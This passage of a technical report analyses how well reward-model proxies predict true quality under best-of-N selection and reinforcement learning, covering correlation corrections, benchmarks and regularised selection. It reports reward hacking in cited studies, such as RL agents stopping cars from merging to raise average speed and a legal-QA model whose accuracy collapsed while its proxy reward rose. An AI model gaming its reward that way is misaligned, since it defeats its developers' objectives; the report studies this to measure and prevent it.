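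When reliability is very low, the correction becomes unstable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models as judges of work tasks, estimated the reliability of human ratings averaged by occupation at 0.093, which would limit any judge's correlation with them to about 0.30. Given the reported uncertainty, the limit could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40, so a measured correlation of 0.10 could correspond to a true correlation anywhere from 0.25 to 0.71 (own arithmetic). Corrected values can also exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) caps such values at 1 and notes that underestimating reliability inflates the corrected correlations.

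### When the gold measure shares the proxy's errors

Spearman's correction assumes that errors in the gold labels are unrelated to the proxy's errors. Suppose that a proxy correlates with the true reward at 0.4 and a gold model correlates with it at 0.8. If their errors are independent, the measured correlation between proxy and gold model is 0.32, and the correction divides this by 0.8 to recover 0.4. If their errors correlate at 0.3, the measured correlation is 0.49, which is already too high, and the correction raises it to 0.61 (own arithmetic).

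Repeated scoring doesn't reveal a gold model's bias, because a biased model that gives the same answer the same score every time still has a measured reliability of 1.

Language models used as judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on 1,000 pairs of answers with known correct choices. Their errors correlated at 0.44 on average, so the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. Errors correlated more strongly between models from the same family. A proxy and a gold model built on the same base model are therefore particularly poor for measuring ρ.

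High agreement between judges isn't always a sign of shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.49 between 13 judges on two datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. It attributes the difference to the GPT-4 labels. But those labels aren't used to calculate the correlation between two judges, so the cause could equally be that answers in that dataset differ more in quality.

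For right-or-wrong labels, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels whose error rates are known. This again requires the judge's errors to be independent of the human's, given the correct answer. If both wrongly accept the same long, confident answer, no correction based on their agreement can detect the mistake. An operator needs a gold measure with different weaknesses, such as running the program or checking the facts.

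### Why selection lowers the correlation

The correlation also depends on how much the proxy rewards vary. Selection narrows their range, so the correlation among high-scoring answers is usually lower than among all answers.

In the normal case we can calculate the drop from the baseline relation T = ρ·P + √(1 − ρ²)·E, in which E is independent of P. Keep only answers with P above a threshold c, and let v be the variance of P among them. Selection doesn't change E, so in the selected group

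- the covariance of P and T is ρ·v
- the variance of T is ρ²·v + 1 − ρ².

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ_selected = ρ·√v / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²·v).

If P has a standard normal distribution, its variance in the selected group is v = 1 + c·λ − λ², where c is the cutoff and λ is the group's average P. Keeping the top 1% gives c = 2.33, λ = 2.67 and v = 0.097. If the correlation among all answers is ρ = 0.6, the correlation within this group is 0.23. The group's average true reward is ρ·λ, or 1.6 standard deviations, above the average for all answers. The table gives other cases for ρ = 0.6, calculated for this report.

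| Share of answers kept | ρ among those kept | Gain in average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| Top 1% | 0.23 | 1.60 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.19 | 2.02 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that under extreme selection, the correlation among the selected answers shrinks in inverse proportion to the threshold. This happens because the selected answers differ so little in proxy reward that what the proxy misses accounts for most of the differences in their true reward. The proxy is no less accurate than before, since each extra standard deviation of proxy reward still predicts an extra ρ standard deviations of true reward.

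A falling correlation during optimisation does not by itself indicate that the true objective has started to fall. A negative correlation among the highest-scoring candidates, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart, is more worrying.

The formula also works in reverse. An operator who has gold labels only for high-scoring answers can estimate the correlation among all answers with

ρ = r / √(r² + v·(1 − r²)),

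where r is the correlation in the selected group and v is the variance of its proxy rewards divided by the variance among all answers. For the top 1% this turns 0.23 back into 0.6. The estimate relies on the relation being equally steep and equally noisy over the whole range, so it can't reveal a defect that affects only part of the range.

### Can a falling correlation serve as an alarm?

The correlation can also rise while the true reward falls. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents on nine proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. With five of the proxies, more capable agents eventually earned less true reward. For several agents, they measured the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, once early in training and once when proxy reward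 was highest.

The correlation was lower after training than before, but in most cases it stayed clearly positive even where the true reward had dropped. It was negative in only one environment, a motorway where the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. The larger models learned to stop cars from merging, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the waiting cars stuck.

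The correlations are probably positive for the same reason that pooled correlations are inflated. Each correlation is computed across runs of one fixed agent. Those runs can differ by luck, for example in how heavy the traffic is, and an easy run raises both rewards. The damage comes from switching to a different agent, and runs of a single agent don't show how that switch affects the true reward.

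The correlation was still somewhat informative. Pairs of proxy and true reward with very high correlations showed no loss of true reward, and those with negative correlations showed the largest losses. With only 30 runs, however, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.12 (own arithmetic), so small changes in it between early and late training mean little.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) proposed using the correlation as a warning sign during training. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and tracked the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of 128 answers. They say that a value near 1 indicates a healthy reward signal, and that a drift towards 0 or below indicates that the proxy has stopped tracking the objective.

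The proxy reward rose throughout training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. The share of questions that the model answered in the proper format fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or its longer texts reached the length limit before the answer line. The rolling correlation stayed near zero for most of the run and ended at −0.02.

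This alarm would have been right, but it is weak evidence for the method. A correlation near zero from early on shows that the proxy was unsuitable from the start, which a test before training could have found. With 128 answers, the standard error at zero is 0.09 (own arithmetic), so many of the dips below zero were probably noise. Each window also pools answers to about 16 different questions, so differences between the questions affect the correlation. And with a threshold near 1, the alarm would go off for almost any reward model, including ones that improve answers considerably.

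The rolling correlation also requires the true reward of every answer in the window. Anyone with those labels can average them to see directly whether the true reward is falling, though the average depends on how answers are scored. Sahoo and Shenk gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out before training. The average true reward on the test questions therefore fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03 (own arithmetic), while the share of correct answers fell by 43 percentage points.

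## Which measurements predict what selection will deliver?

Developers rarely publish a reward model's within-prompt correlation. They usually report its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, gives each prompt a better and a worse answer and checks whether the reward model scores the better one higher. Because both answers are to the same prompt, differences between prompts can't inflate the accuracy as they inflate a pooled correlation.

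### Converting pairwise accuracy into a correlation

If proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, pairwise accuracy and ρ determine each other. For two random candidates, the difference in proxy reward and the difference in true reward are also jointly normal, with the same correlation ρ. The proxy orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

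accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, and 0.66 to about 73%. In the other direction, ρ = sin(π·(accuracy − 1/2)). Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, wrote the same relation as an integral and solved it numerically, but the integral has this closed form (own calculation).

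The table adds the gain that the normal baseline predicts for best-of-16 (own arithmetic).

| Pairs ordered correctly | ρ | True gain at N = 16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |

An accuracy of 60% delivers almost a third of the attainable gain. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.03 to ρ near 50%, and about half as much between 80% and 90%.

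The conversion from pairwise accuracy to correlation fails when true rewards aren't normal. Proxies A and B from the earlier example score right and wrong answers, and differ mainly in A's defect in the top 1% of scores. Both order 75% of right–wrong pairs correctly. The formula gives a correlation of 0.71, but each proxy's Spearman correlation with correctness is 0.43 (own arithmetic). Neither pairwise accuracy nor correlation reveals the defect that makes A much worse than B at large N.

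The formula also fails when the pairs aren't random candidates from the reference policy. Benchmark builders often pair answers that clearly differ in quality, which makes the test easier. A proxy with ρ = 0.3 orders 60% of random pairs correctly, but 75% of pairs whose true rewards are three standard deviations apart. Applying the formula to the 75% figure would give ρ = 0.7 (own arithmetic).

### Similar accuracy, different gains

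Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, but randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each one. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they selected from 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts, and also trained the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

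They then divided the gain in gold reward from following the proxy by the gain from following the gold model. This ratio is the same share of the ideal gain that Landesberg measured for language-model judges, and it equals ρ under the normal baseline.

Across the combinations, accuracy had a Pearson correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, so it explained 57% and 41% of the variance (own arithmetic). Combinations with similar accuracy could still have quite different results. The gold reward hardly fell under stronger selection when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably with nearly every proxy when 15% of the labels were reversed.

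Swapping the proxy and the gold model doesn't change how often they agree, so the accuracy stays the same, but the share of the gain did change. Correlation is also symmetric, so it couldn't have predicted this difference. The downturns are weaker evidence about real reward models, because a gold model trained on wrong labels is a poor stand-in for the true reward, and all 90 combinations come from ten closely related models.

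In tests by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted best-of-N results slightly better when it was measured with more answers per prompt. The Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.635 with two answers per prompt to 0.656 with five, which form ten pairs. Reliability improved more clearly, with the spread between repeated tests falling from 0.039 to 0.015. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank in larger tests. For a fixed number of noisy human comparisons, more answers per prompt still helped to predict best-of-N results, but the gains shrank quickly.

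Choosing between accuracy and correlation made almost no difference. With five answers per prompt, the average within-prompt Spearman correlation also reached 0.66. A measure of whether score gaps match the probability of winning reached only 0.17, which is unsurprising because best-of-N ignores the size of the gaps.

The choice of prompts mattered far more. Best-of-N results in mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts but only 0.24 with accuracy on programming prompts. An operator should therefore measure accuracy on the kind of prompt the system will receive.

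### Tests that resemble best-of-N

A benchmark may predict best-of-N better if it asks the reward model to pick one answer out of several. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building such a test for mathematics, where a correctness check can serve as the true reward. They first measured what the tests should predict. For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-N on up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted the formula of Gao and colleagues, d·(α − β·d), to both the proxy and the true reward. They define the degree of overoptimisation as

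γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true reward's curve).

If the curves coincide, γ is zero. In the normal case with standardised rewards, both curves are nearly straight lines through zero and their slopes have the ratio ρ, so γ is about (1 − ρ)/ρ. This gives 2.3 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.43 at ρ = 0.7 (own arithmetic). Despite its name, γ mostly measures the shortfall relative to the true gain, and it can be large even without a downturn.

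Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 scored answers, so a small test that predicts it would save a lot of computation. The table shows how much of the variance in γ some of the tests explained for a policy specialised in mathematics. A reward model passed an item only if it scored every right answer above every wrong one.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Variance in γ explained |
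|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% |
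| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The tests ranked in the same order for a second, general-purpose policy. The test in the first row is the mathematics part of RewardBench. Its right answers are written by humans, skip steps and average 219 tokens, while its wrong answers are written by a machine and average 407. A reward model can therefore often tell the two apart without checking the mathematics. Rewriting the right answer and drawing wrong answers from several models removes most of this difference.

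The highest figures are probably somewhat too high. Kim and colleagues compared 16 tests on only 14 reward models, and the test that scores best in a noisy comparison has often benefited from chance (the winner's curse). They also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict γ. One test that tracked γ very closely explained 74% of the variance in reinforcement learning results, while another explained more than 83%. When they applied their advice to programming and safety with nine reward models, their test predicted best-of-16 results better than the existing benchmarks did, although the linear relation in safety wasn't statistically significant.

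*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar format. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one right answer from four, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark covers six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and following exact instructions. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

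Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of the drop comes from comparing the right answer with three wrong answers instead of one. If scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a model that scores the right answer above a single wrong answer 90% of the time scores it above all three wrong answers 78% of the time (own arithmetic).

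Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models and report that scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-N results. They found the scores helpful but less dependable for reinforcement learning, because performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning.

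A strong correlation between benchmark scores and later results across reward models helps an operator choose which model to try, but it doesn't show how much gain to expect. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models and includes flawed ones by design, whereas best-of-N usually has to distinguish between similar answers from a single model. Malik and colleagues also note that a benchmark's correlation with later results depends on which tasks the researchers choose, so these correlations can't be compared between benchmarks.

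### The policy's own answers and the variance of the reward

A reward model can be accurate on a benchmark but much less accurate on the answers it will have to rank. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models to guide the same policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward models differed in how many of their training prompts had answers from the policy itself. The rest had answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows three of these models and a perfectly accurate one, which the researchers made by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

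| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Perfectly accurate model | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

A benchmark of UltraFeedback answers would rank the model in the first row well above the one in the third. On the policy's own answers, however, the correlation under the normal conversion is 0.27 for the first model and 0.48 for the third, so best-of-N would gain almost 80% more with the third (own arithmetic).

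Razin and colleagues tested these models in reinforcement learning instead of best-of-N. Models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but less accurate on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy on the policy's own answers wasn't enough to predict the gain in true reward. Its Pearson correlation with the gain after one pass through the training data was −0.28, mainly because the policy improved so slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate model. The variance of the reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, so their exact values mean little.

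Variance here means how much the proxy reward varies across the policy's outputs to one prompt, after all the reward models are put on a common scale. It affects training because policy-gradient methods make an output more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If all likely outputs have nearly the same reward, each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time (own arithmetic). In the first few passes through the data, training on some imperfect proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse.

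Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. The perfectly accurate model in the table would therefore be ideal for best-of-N, even though a policy trained on it improves slowly. Moving scores closer together hurts only if rounding turns small differences into ties. The variance of the true reward still matters, because selection can improve the result only a little when the candidates are about equally good.

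Wen and colleagues' results seem to contradict the advice to test reward models on the policy's own answers. Accuracy on such answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on RewardBench's original answers. These results may differ from those of Razin and colleagues because the two groups made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels, which should make a reward model worse on answers from any source. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, so a model could get better on one source and worse on another. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training answers, so testing on the policy's own answers is the safer choice.

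### Tail excess

Pairwise accuracy gives equal weight to pairs from the whole ranking, while best-of-N depends increasingly on the top. Gui and colleagues propose a measure that looks only there, which they call tail excess. For pools of 32 answers per prompt, they calculate it as follows:

- Rank the 32 answers to a prompt by proxy reward.
- Average the true reward of the top four, which are the top 12.5%.
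- Subtract the average true reward of all 32.
- Average the differences over all prompts.

A positive result means the highest-scoring answers are better than a random answer, and a negative result means they are worse. Like best-of-N, the measure depends only on the order of the scores.

Tail excess is the average of the calibration curve Q(u) over the top ranks, minus the mean true reward. If the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, it equals about 1.65·ρ standard deviations of true reward (own arithmetic), so it adds no information beyond the correlation. It can add information only when the two rewards are related differently at the top of the ranking than in the rest of it.

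The best evidence that pairwise accuracy can largely miss differences in the tail comes from Gui and colleagues' mathematics experiment with the reward model Tulu-3 8B. Pairwise accuracy was nearly the same whether the model scored answers with the wrong question or with no question, but only the answer-only version had a clear downturn. Among the top-scoring 1% of answers, the share that were right was 2.3 percentage points above average with the wrong question and 3.1 points below average with the answer alone.

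Measuring accuracy over a wide tail can miss a defect in a narrower one. Proxy A's defect is in the top 1% of answers by proxy score. The top eighth is correct 29 percentage points more often than average, so the proxy looks safe, but the top 1% is correct 39 points less often than average (own arithmetic). A pool of 32 answers per prompt is too small to isolate the top 1%.

### Testing a cap on N with held-out data

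Gui and colleagues use tail excess to decide whether to cap N. They split the prompts for each task into two halves and calculate the tail excess on one half. If it is negative, they cap N at the value between 1 and 32 that gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they keep N = 32. They then measure how much the cap changes accuracy on the other half, and repeat the procedure with the halves swapped. Testing the cap on separate prompts avoids a winner's curse, which would overstate its benefit.

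The 65 combinations of task and reward model gave 130 tests. In nine of them, the best cap from one half clearly improved accuracy on the other half, and eight of those nine were in programming. Tail excess predicted these nine very well. When a test where the cap helped was paired with one where it didn't, the test where it helped had the lower tail excess in 98.3% of pairs.

Plain pairwise accuracy did almost as well, at 97.2%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The spread of the highest proxy scores, which requires no labels, reached only 35.5%, worse than guessing. The shape of the score distribution therefore can't replace information about which answers are right.

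The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six with negative tail excess. But 82% of the gain in those six (own arithmetic) came from four combinations in which the reward model ranked most pairs wrongly, and a simple rule against selecting with such a proxy would have excluded them. In the other two, pairwise accuracy was barely above chance, which would also have been a reason for suspicion. No test on real reward models in their normal format has yet shown that tail excess can identify a proxy with good pairwise accuracy and a bad tail.

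Like the turning point, tail excess depends on the policy that wrote the answers. For the reward model Eurus-7B on programming problems, the tail excess was +13 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The wrong programs at the top of the rankings were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to have valid syntax and a description of what the function does, so a quick look at them might not reveal the problem.

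The main requirement is labels. Around 500 prompts with 32 answers each require about 16,000 labels per task. The mathematics experiment, with 256 answers to each of 500 problems, required 128,000. Labeling at this scale is practical when a program can check the answers, and the same labels can be used for any number of reward models. Human raters would usually be too expensive.

An operator who needs only the tail excess of one reward model could label the top four answers and four random ones for each prompt, which cuts the number of labels from 16,000 to about 4,000. To estimate the whole curve and use it to choose a cap, the operator also needs labels from the rest of the ranking.

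An operator who has already chosen N can test it directly with fewer labels, by labelling the selected answer and one random answer for each prompt. With 500 prompts, this takes 1,000 labels and estimates the gain in accuracy with a standard error of at most about three percentage points (own arithmetic). That is precise enough to detect the losses of 16 or 17 points that two of the reward models caused in programming, but not a loss of one or two points. The test also works for N far above 32, because people label only two answers per prompt, however many the reward model scores.

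## When does regularised selection help most?

Regularised selection lets an operator with a weak proxy keep drawing many candidates but choose among them differently. It adds to the proxy reward a term that favours answers typical of the reference policy. This helps most when the proxy correlates weakly with the true reward, provided that the added term contains information the proxy lacks.

### Adding average similarity to the proxy reward

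Jinnai and colleagues proposed regularised best-of-N in April 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 under the name MBR-BoN. For each candidate, the method calculates

proxy reward + β · (average similarity to the other candidates)

and returns the candidate with the highest total. To measure similarity, the researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

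The constant β sets the strength of the second term. With β = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-N. As β grows, the proxy matters less, and in the limit the method returns the candidate most similar to all the others. This limit is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older technique used in machine translation and other fields without a reward model.

The table applies the rule to the five summaries from the first example, with invented similarities.

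| Candidate summary | True reward | Proxy reward | Average similarity | Total, β = 20 | Total, β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misses the main point | 2 | 3 | 0.475 | 12.5 | 98 |
| B: correct but vague | 5 | 4 | 0.675 | 17.5 | **139** |
| C: complete and accurate | 8 | 7 | 0.65 | **20** | 137 |
| D: mostly accurate, ends with a stray request for advice | 6 | 9 | 0.50 | 19 | 109 |
| E: clumsy, with one mistake | 4 | 2 | 0.55 | 13 | 112 |

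Best-of-5 returns D. Regularised selection returns C, the best summary, once β exceeds 13.3, because C's higher similarity then outweighs its lower proxy reward. Above β = 120 it returns B, which resembles the other summaries most but is vague (own arithmetic), so too much regularisation can be worse than none.

These thresholds depend on the scale of the proxy. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by ten would also multiply the β needed for the method to move from D to C by ten.

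### One proxy and three gold models

The clearest evidence that the correlation matters comes from an experiment by Jinnai and colleagues that kept the proxy fixed and changed the gold model. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 AlpacaFarm instructions with Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and selected among them using a reward model called SHP-Large as the proxy. They then scored the selected answers with three other reward models, each serving as a gold model.

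| Gold model | Spearman correlation with SHP-Large | Best β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-XL | 0.66 | near 0 | little or no advantage over best-of-N |
| OASST | 0.29 | 0.1 to 1.0 | regularisation wins |
| PairRM | 0.20 | 0.1 to 1.0 | regularisation wins |

Every row uses the same proxy scores and candidates, so a difference in scale can't explain why the best β differs. Jinnai and colleagues conclude that the strength of the correlation seems to be the main factor.

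However, this comparison uses only three gold models, and SHP-XL differs from the other two in more than its correlation. Its developers trained it in the same way as the proxy, SHP-Large, so the two models probably share many errors. When a gold model rewards the same mistakes as the proxy, a term that removes those mistakes looks useless or harmful, though people might still have preferred the regularised choices.

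### Why β doesn't follow the correlation across reward models

In the published version, Jinnai and colleagues used the reward model Eurus as the gold model and added the helpfulness and harmlessness prompt sets from Anthropic's preference data. They chose β from values between 0.000001 and 20 using 1,000 development prompts per dataset, then tested it on separate prompts.

| Proxy | ρ with Eurus on AlpacaFarm | β, AlpacaFarm | β, helpfulness | β, harmlessness |
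|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 |
| SHP-XL | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| OASST | 0.40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Regularised selection beat both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings. OASST has the highest correlation, but its best β, 20, is also the largest, which seems to contradict the first experiment. This is probably because OASST's scores cover a wider range than those of the SHP models, so the similarity term needs a larger multiplier to have the same influence. The best β for OASST may be even higher, since 20 was the largest value tested.

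To compare the strength of regularisation across reward models, an operator can convert β to standardised units:

weight = β · SD(similarity) / SD(proxy reward),

with both standard deviations taken among candidates for the same prompt. In the example with five summaries, β = 20 corresponds to a weight of 0.61 (own arithmetic).

Within a single reward model, the best β does rise as the correlation falls. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) used the same three datasets, again with Eurus as the gold model. For SHP-Large, the correlations were 0.38 on helpfulness, 0.29 on AlpacaFarm and 0.09 on harmlessness, and the best values of β were 0.05, 0.5 and 1 respectively. For SHP-XL, the correlations were 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14, and the best values of β were 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The spread of the scores may also differ between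 datasets, which could explain part of the change in β.

The correlation between the proxy and the true objective doesn't fully predict whether regularisation helps. One of the proxies that Jinnai and colleagues trained on AlpacaFarm data had a correlation of only 0.36 with its gold model, yet regularised selection using that proxy did no better than best-of-N.

Regularised selection can also produce better training data. Jinnai and colleagues used OASST to build pairs of good and bad answers, then trained Mistral on them with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Taking the good answers from regularised selection gave better models than taking them from best-of-N, whether Eurus or GPT-4o was used as the judge.

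### Similarity as a second predictor

Regularisation can improve the choice only if the regularisation term distinguishes between candidates in a way that the proxy doesn't. People often describe regularisation as a way to trust the proxy less, but that isn't enough by itself, because scaling down every score equally doesn't change the winner.

Average similarity can be treated as a second, weak predictor of the true reward. Let ρ be the proxy's correlation with the true reward, s the similarity's correlation with the true reward, and c the correlation between proxy and similarity. If all three quantities are jointly normal, the best weighted sum of proxy and similarity has a correlation with the true reward of

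√( (ρ² + s² − 2·ρ·s·c) / (1 − c²) ),

and the best weight on similarity, in standardised units, is

(s − c·ρ) / (ρ − c·s).

The table assumes that s = 0.2 and c = 0.1. These inputs are assumptions, not measurements, and the results are own arithmetic.

| ρ, proxy alone | Best weight on similarity | ρ, best combination | Increase in true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 8% |
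| 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 35% |
| 0.09 | 2.73 | 0.21 | 136% |

The same weak predictor adds almost nothing to a good proxy but more than doubles the gain from a very poor one. The best weight also rises as the proxy gets worse, as it did in the experiments with SHP-Large. At ρ = 0.66 the best weight isn't zero, but a gain of 2% would be hard to detect in an experiment.

The result also depends on how much the two predictors overlap. If the correlation c between similarity and the proxy is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the best weight on similarity at ρ = 0.66 falls almost to zero, because the proxy already includes nearly everything that similarity could add. At ρ = 0.20, the combination's correlation with the true objective still reaches 0.25 (own arithmetic). If s, the correlation between similarity and the true objective, is smaller than c·ρ, the best weight is negative,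 so an operator should prefer unusual answers.

The absolute advantage grows with the number of candidates, so regularisation helps more at N = 128 than at N = 4. In the normal model, the advantage equals the increase in correlation times m(N). Jinnai and colleagues also found larger improvements with more samples, but that doesn't confirm this explanation, because a term that filters out rare, badly overrated answers would have the same effect.

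### Win rates at correlations from 0.09 to 0.75

Ichihara and colleagues tested regularised selection on 15 combinations of five proxies and three datasets. For each prompt, they compared each method's answer with the best-of-128 answer, counting a win if Eurus scored the method's answer higher and half a win for a tie. A win rate above 50% means the method improved on best-of-128. The table shows seven combinations across the range of correlations. The last column gives the win rate that the normal model predicts with s = 0.2 and c = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

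| Proxy and prompts | ρ | Random answer | Most similar answer | Regularised selection | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large, harmlessness | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% | 59% |
| SHP-XL, harmlessness | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% | 57% |
| SHP-Large, AlpacaFarm | 0.29 | 30.3% | 42.8% | 50.2% | 54% |
| OASST, helpfulness | 0.39 | 23.6% | 41.4% | 52.5% | 53% |
| SHP-XL, helpfulness | 0.50 | 15.1% | 33.2% | 50.1% | 52% |
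| RM-Mistral-7B, harmlessness | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 49.9% | 51% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.8% | 6.1% | 49.9% | 51% |

Regularisation clearly helped at the two lowest correlations. In the nine combinations with ρ between 0.29 and 0.39, its win rate ranged from 49.0% to 52.5%, and in the four at 0.50 or above, it was within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. With 805 or 1,000 prompts per dataset, the standard error is at most 1.8 percentage points (own arithmetic), so most of the results in the middle range could be due to chance.

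The model predicts the size of the effect roughly correctly at both ends but somewhat overestimates it in between. Its assumption about s, the correlation between similarity and the gold reward, is also plausible. The win rates of the most similar answer and the random answer on AlpacaFarm imply a correlation of 0.17 to 0.25 when the four weaker proxies are used (own arithmetic). The figure is higher for the strongest proxy, probably because the normal model fits it poorly. There is no comparable check on the assumed value of c.

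With SHP-Large on harmlessness prompts, a random answer did about as well as the best-of-128 winner. At ρ = 0.09, the normal baseline predicts that a random answer would beat that winner only 43% of the time (own arithmetic). The proxy was even less useful for choosing among the top candidates than its correlation suggests, which made it easier to improve on.

The two clear successes use the same prompts and two closely related reward models. They fit the idea that regularisation helps weak proxies most, but something particular to these prompts could also explain them. For example, if most candidates refuse a harmful request and a few comply, the similarity term favours refusing.

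### Regularisation as protection against the worst case

Jinnai and colleagues justified their method mainly by experiment. Ichihara and colleagues give it a theoretical basis by showing that regularisation is equivalent to preparing for the worst error the proxy could have made. In their setup, an adversary may lower the proxy rewards within limits, and an operator wants the best result after the adversary has acted. The regulariser determines the limits, and β determines their width.

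With a KL penalty, the adversary may subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each answer y, as long as

average of exp(Δ(y)/β) over the reference policy ≤ 1.

Δ(y) therefore can't exceed β·log(1/p), where p is the probability of y under the reference policy. At β = 1, the adversary can subtract at most 0.7 points from an answer the policy gives half the time, but up to 4.6 points from one it gives 1% of the time (own arithmetic), so the penalty guards against large errors on rare answers.

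With the similarity term, the errors of two answers may differ by at most β times the distance between them, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. At β = 20, the errors may differ by 2 points for two answers with a similarity of 0.9, and by 10 points for two with a similarity of 0.5. The rule therefore protects against proxies that misjudge a whole type of answer, but not against proxies that overreact to small changes.

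The stray request for advice that misled the reward models of Stiennon and colleagues is a small change of this kind. In the example with five summaries, the one containing it had a clearly lower similarity than the best one. With a real embedding model, one extra sentence might barely change the similarity, and the regulariser would then fail to catch the problem.

A weak proxy makes larger errors, so under this theory β should also be larger when ρ is low. Guarding against large errors is needlessly cautious when the proxy is good, which Ichihara and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They didn't check whether the errors of real reward models stay within the limits the theorems assume. A worst-case guarantee also doesn't show that answers improve on average.

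The theorems cover stochastic versions of the method, which assign each candidate a probability and then draw one. Ichihara and colleagues say the guarantees don't apply directly to the original, deterministic version, which always returns the same candidate. But the equivalence holds for any policy, including a deterministic one, so the original rule has the best worst case among all deterministic rules (own calculation).

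### Closeness to the reference policy, or consensus?

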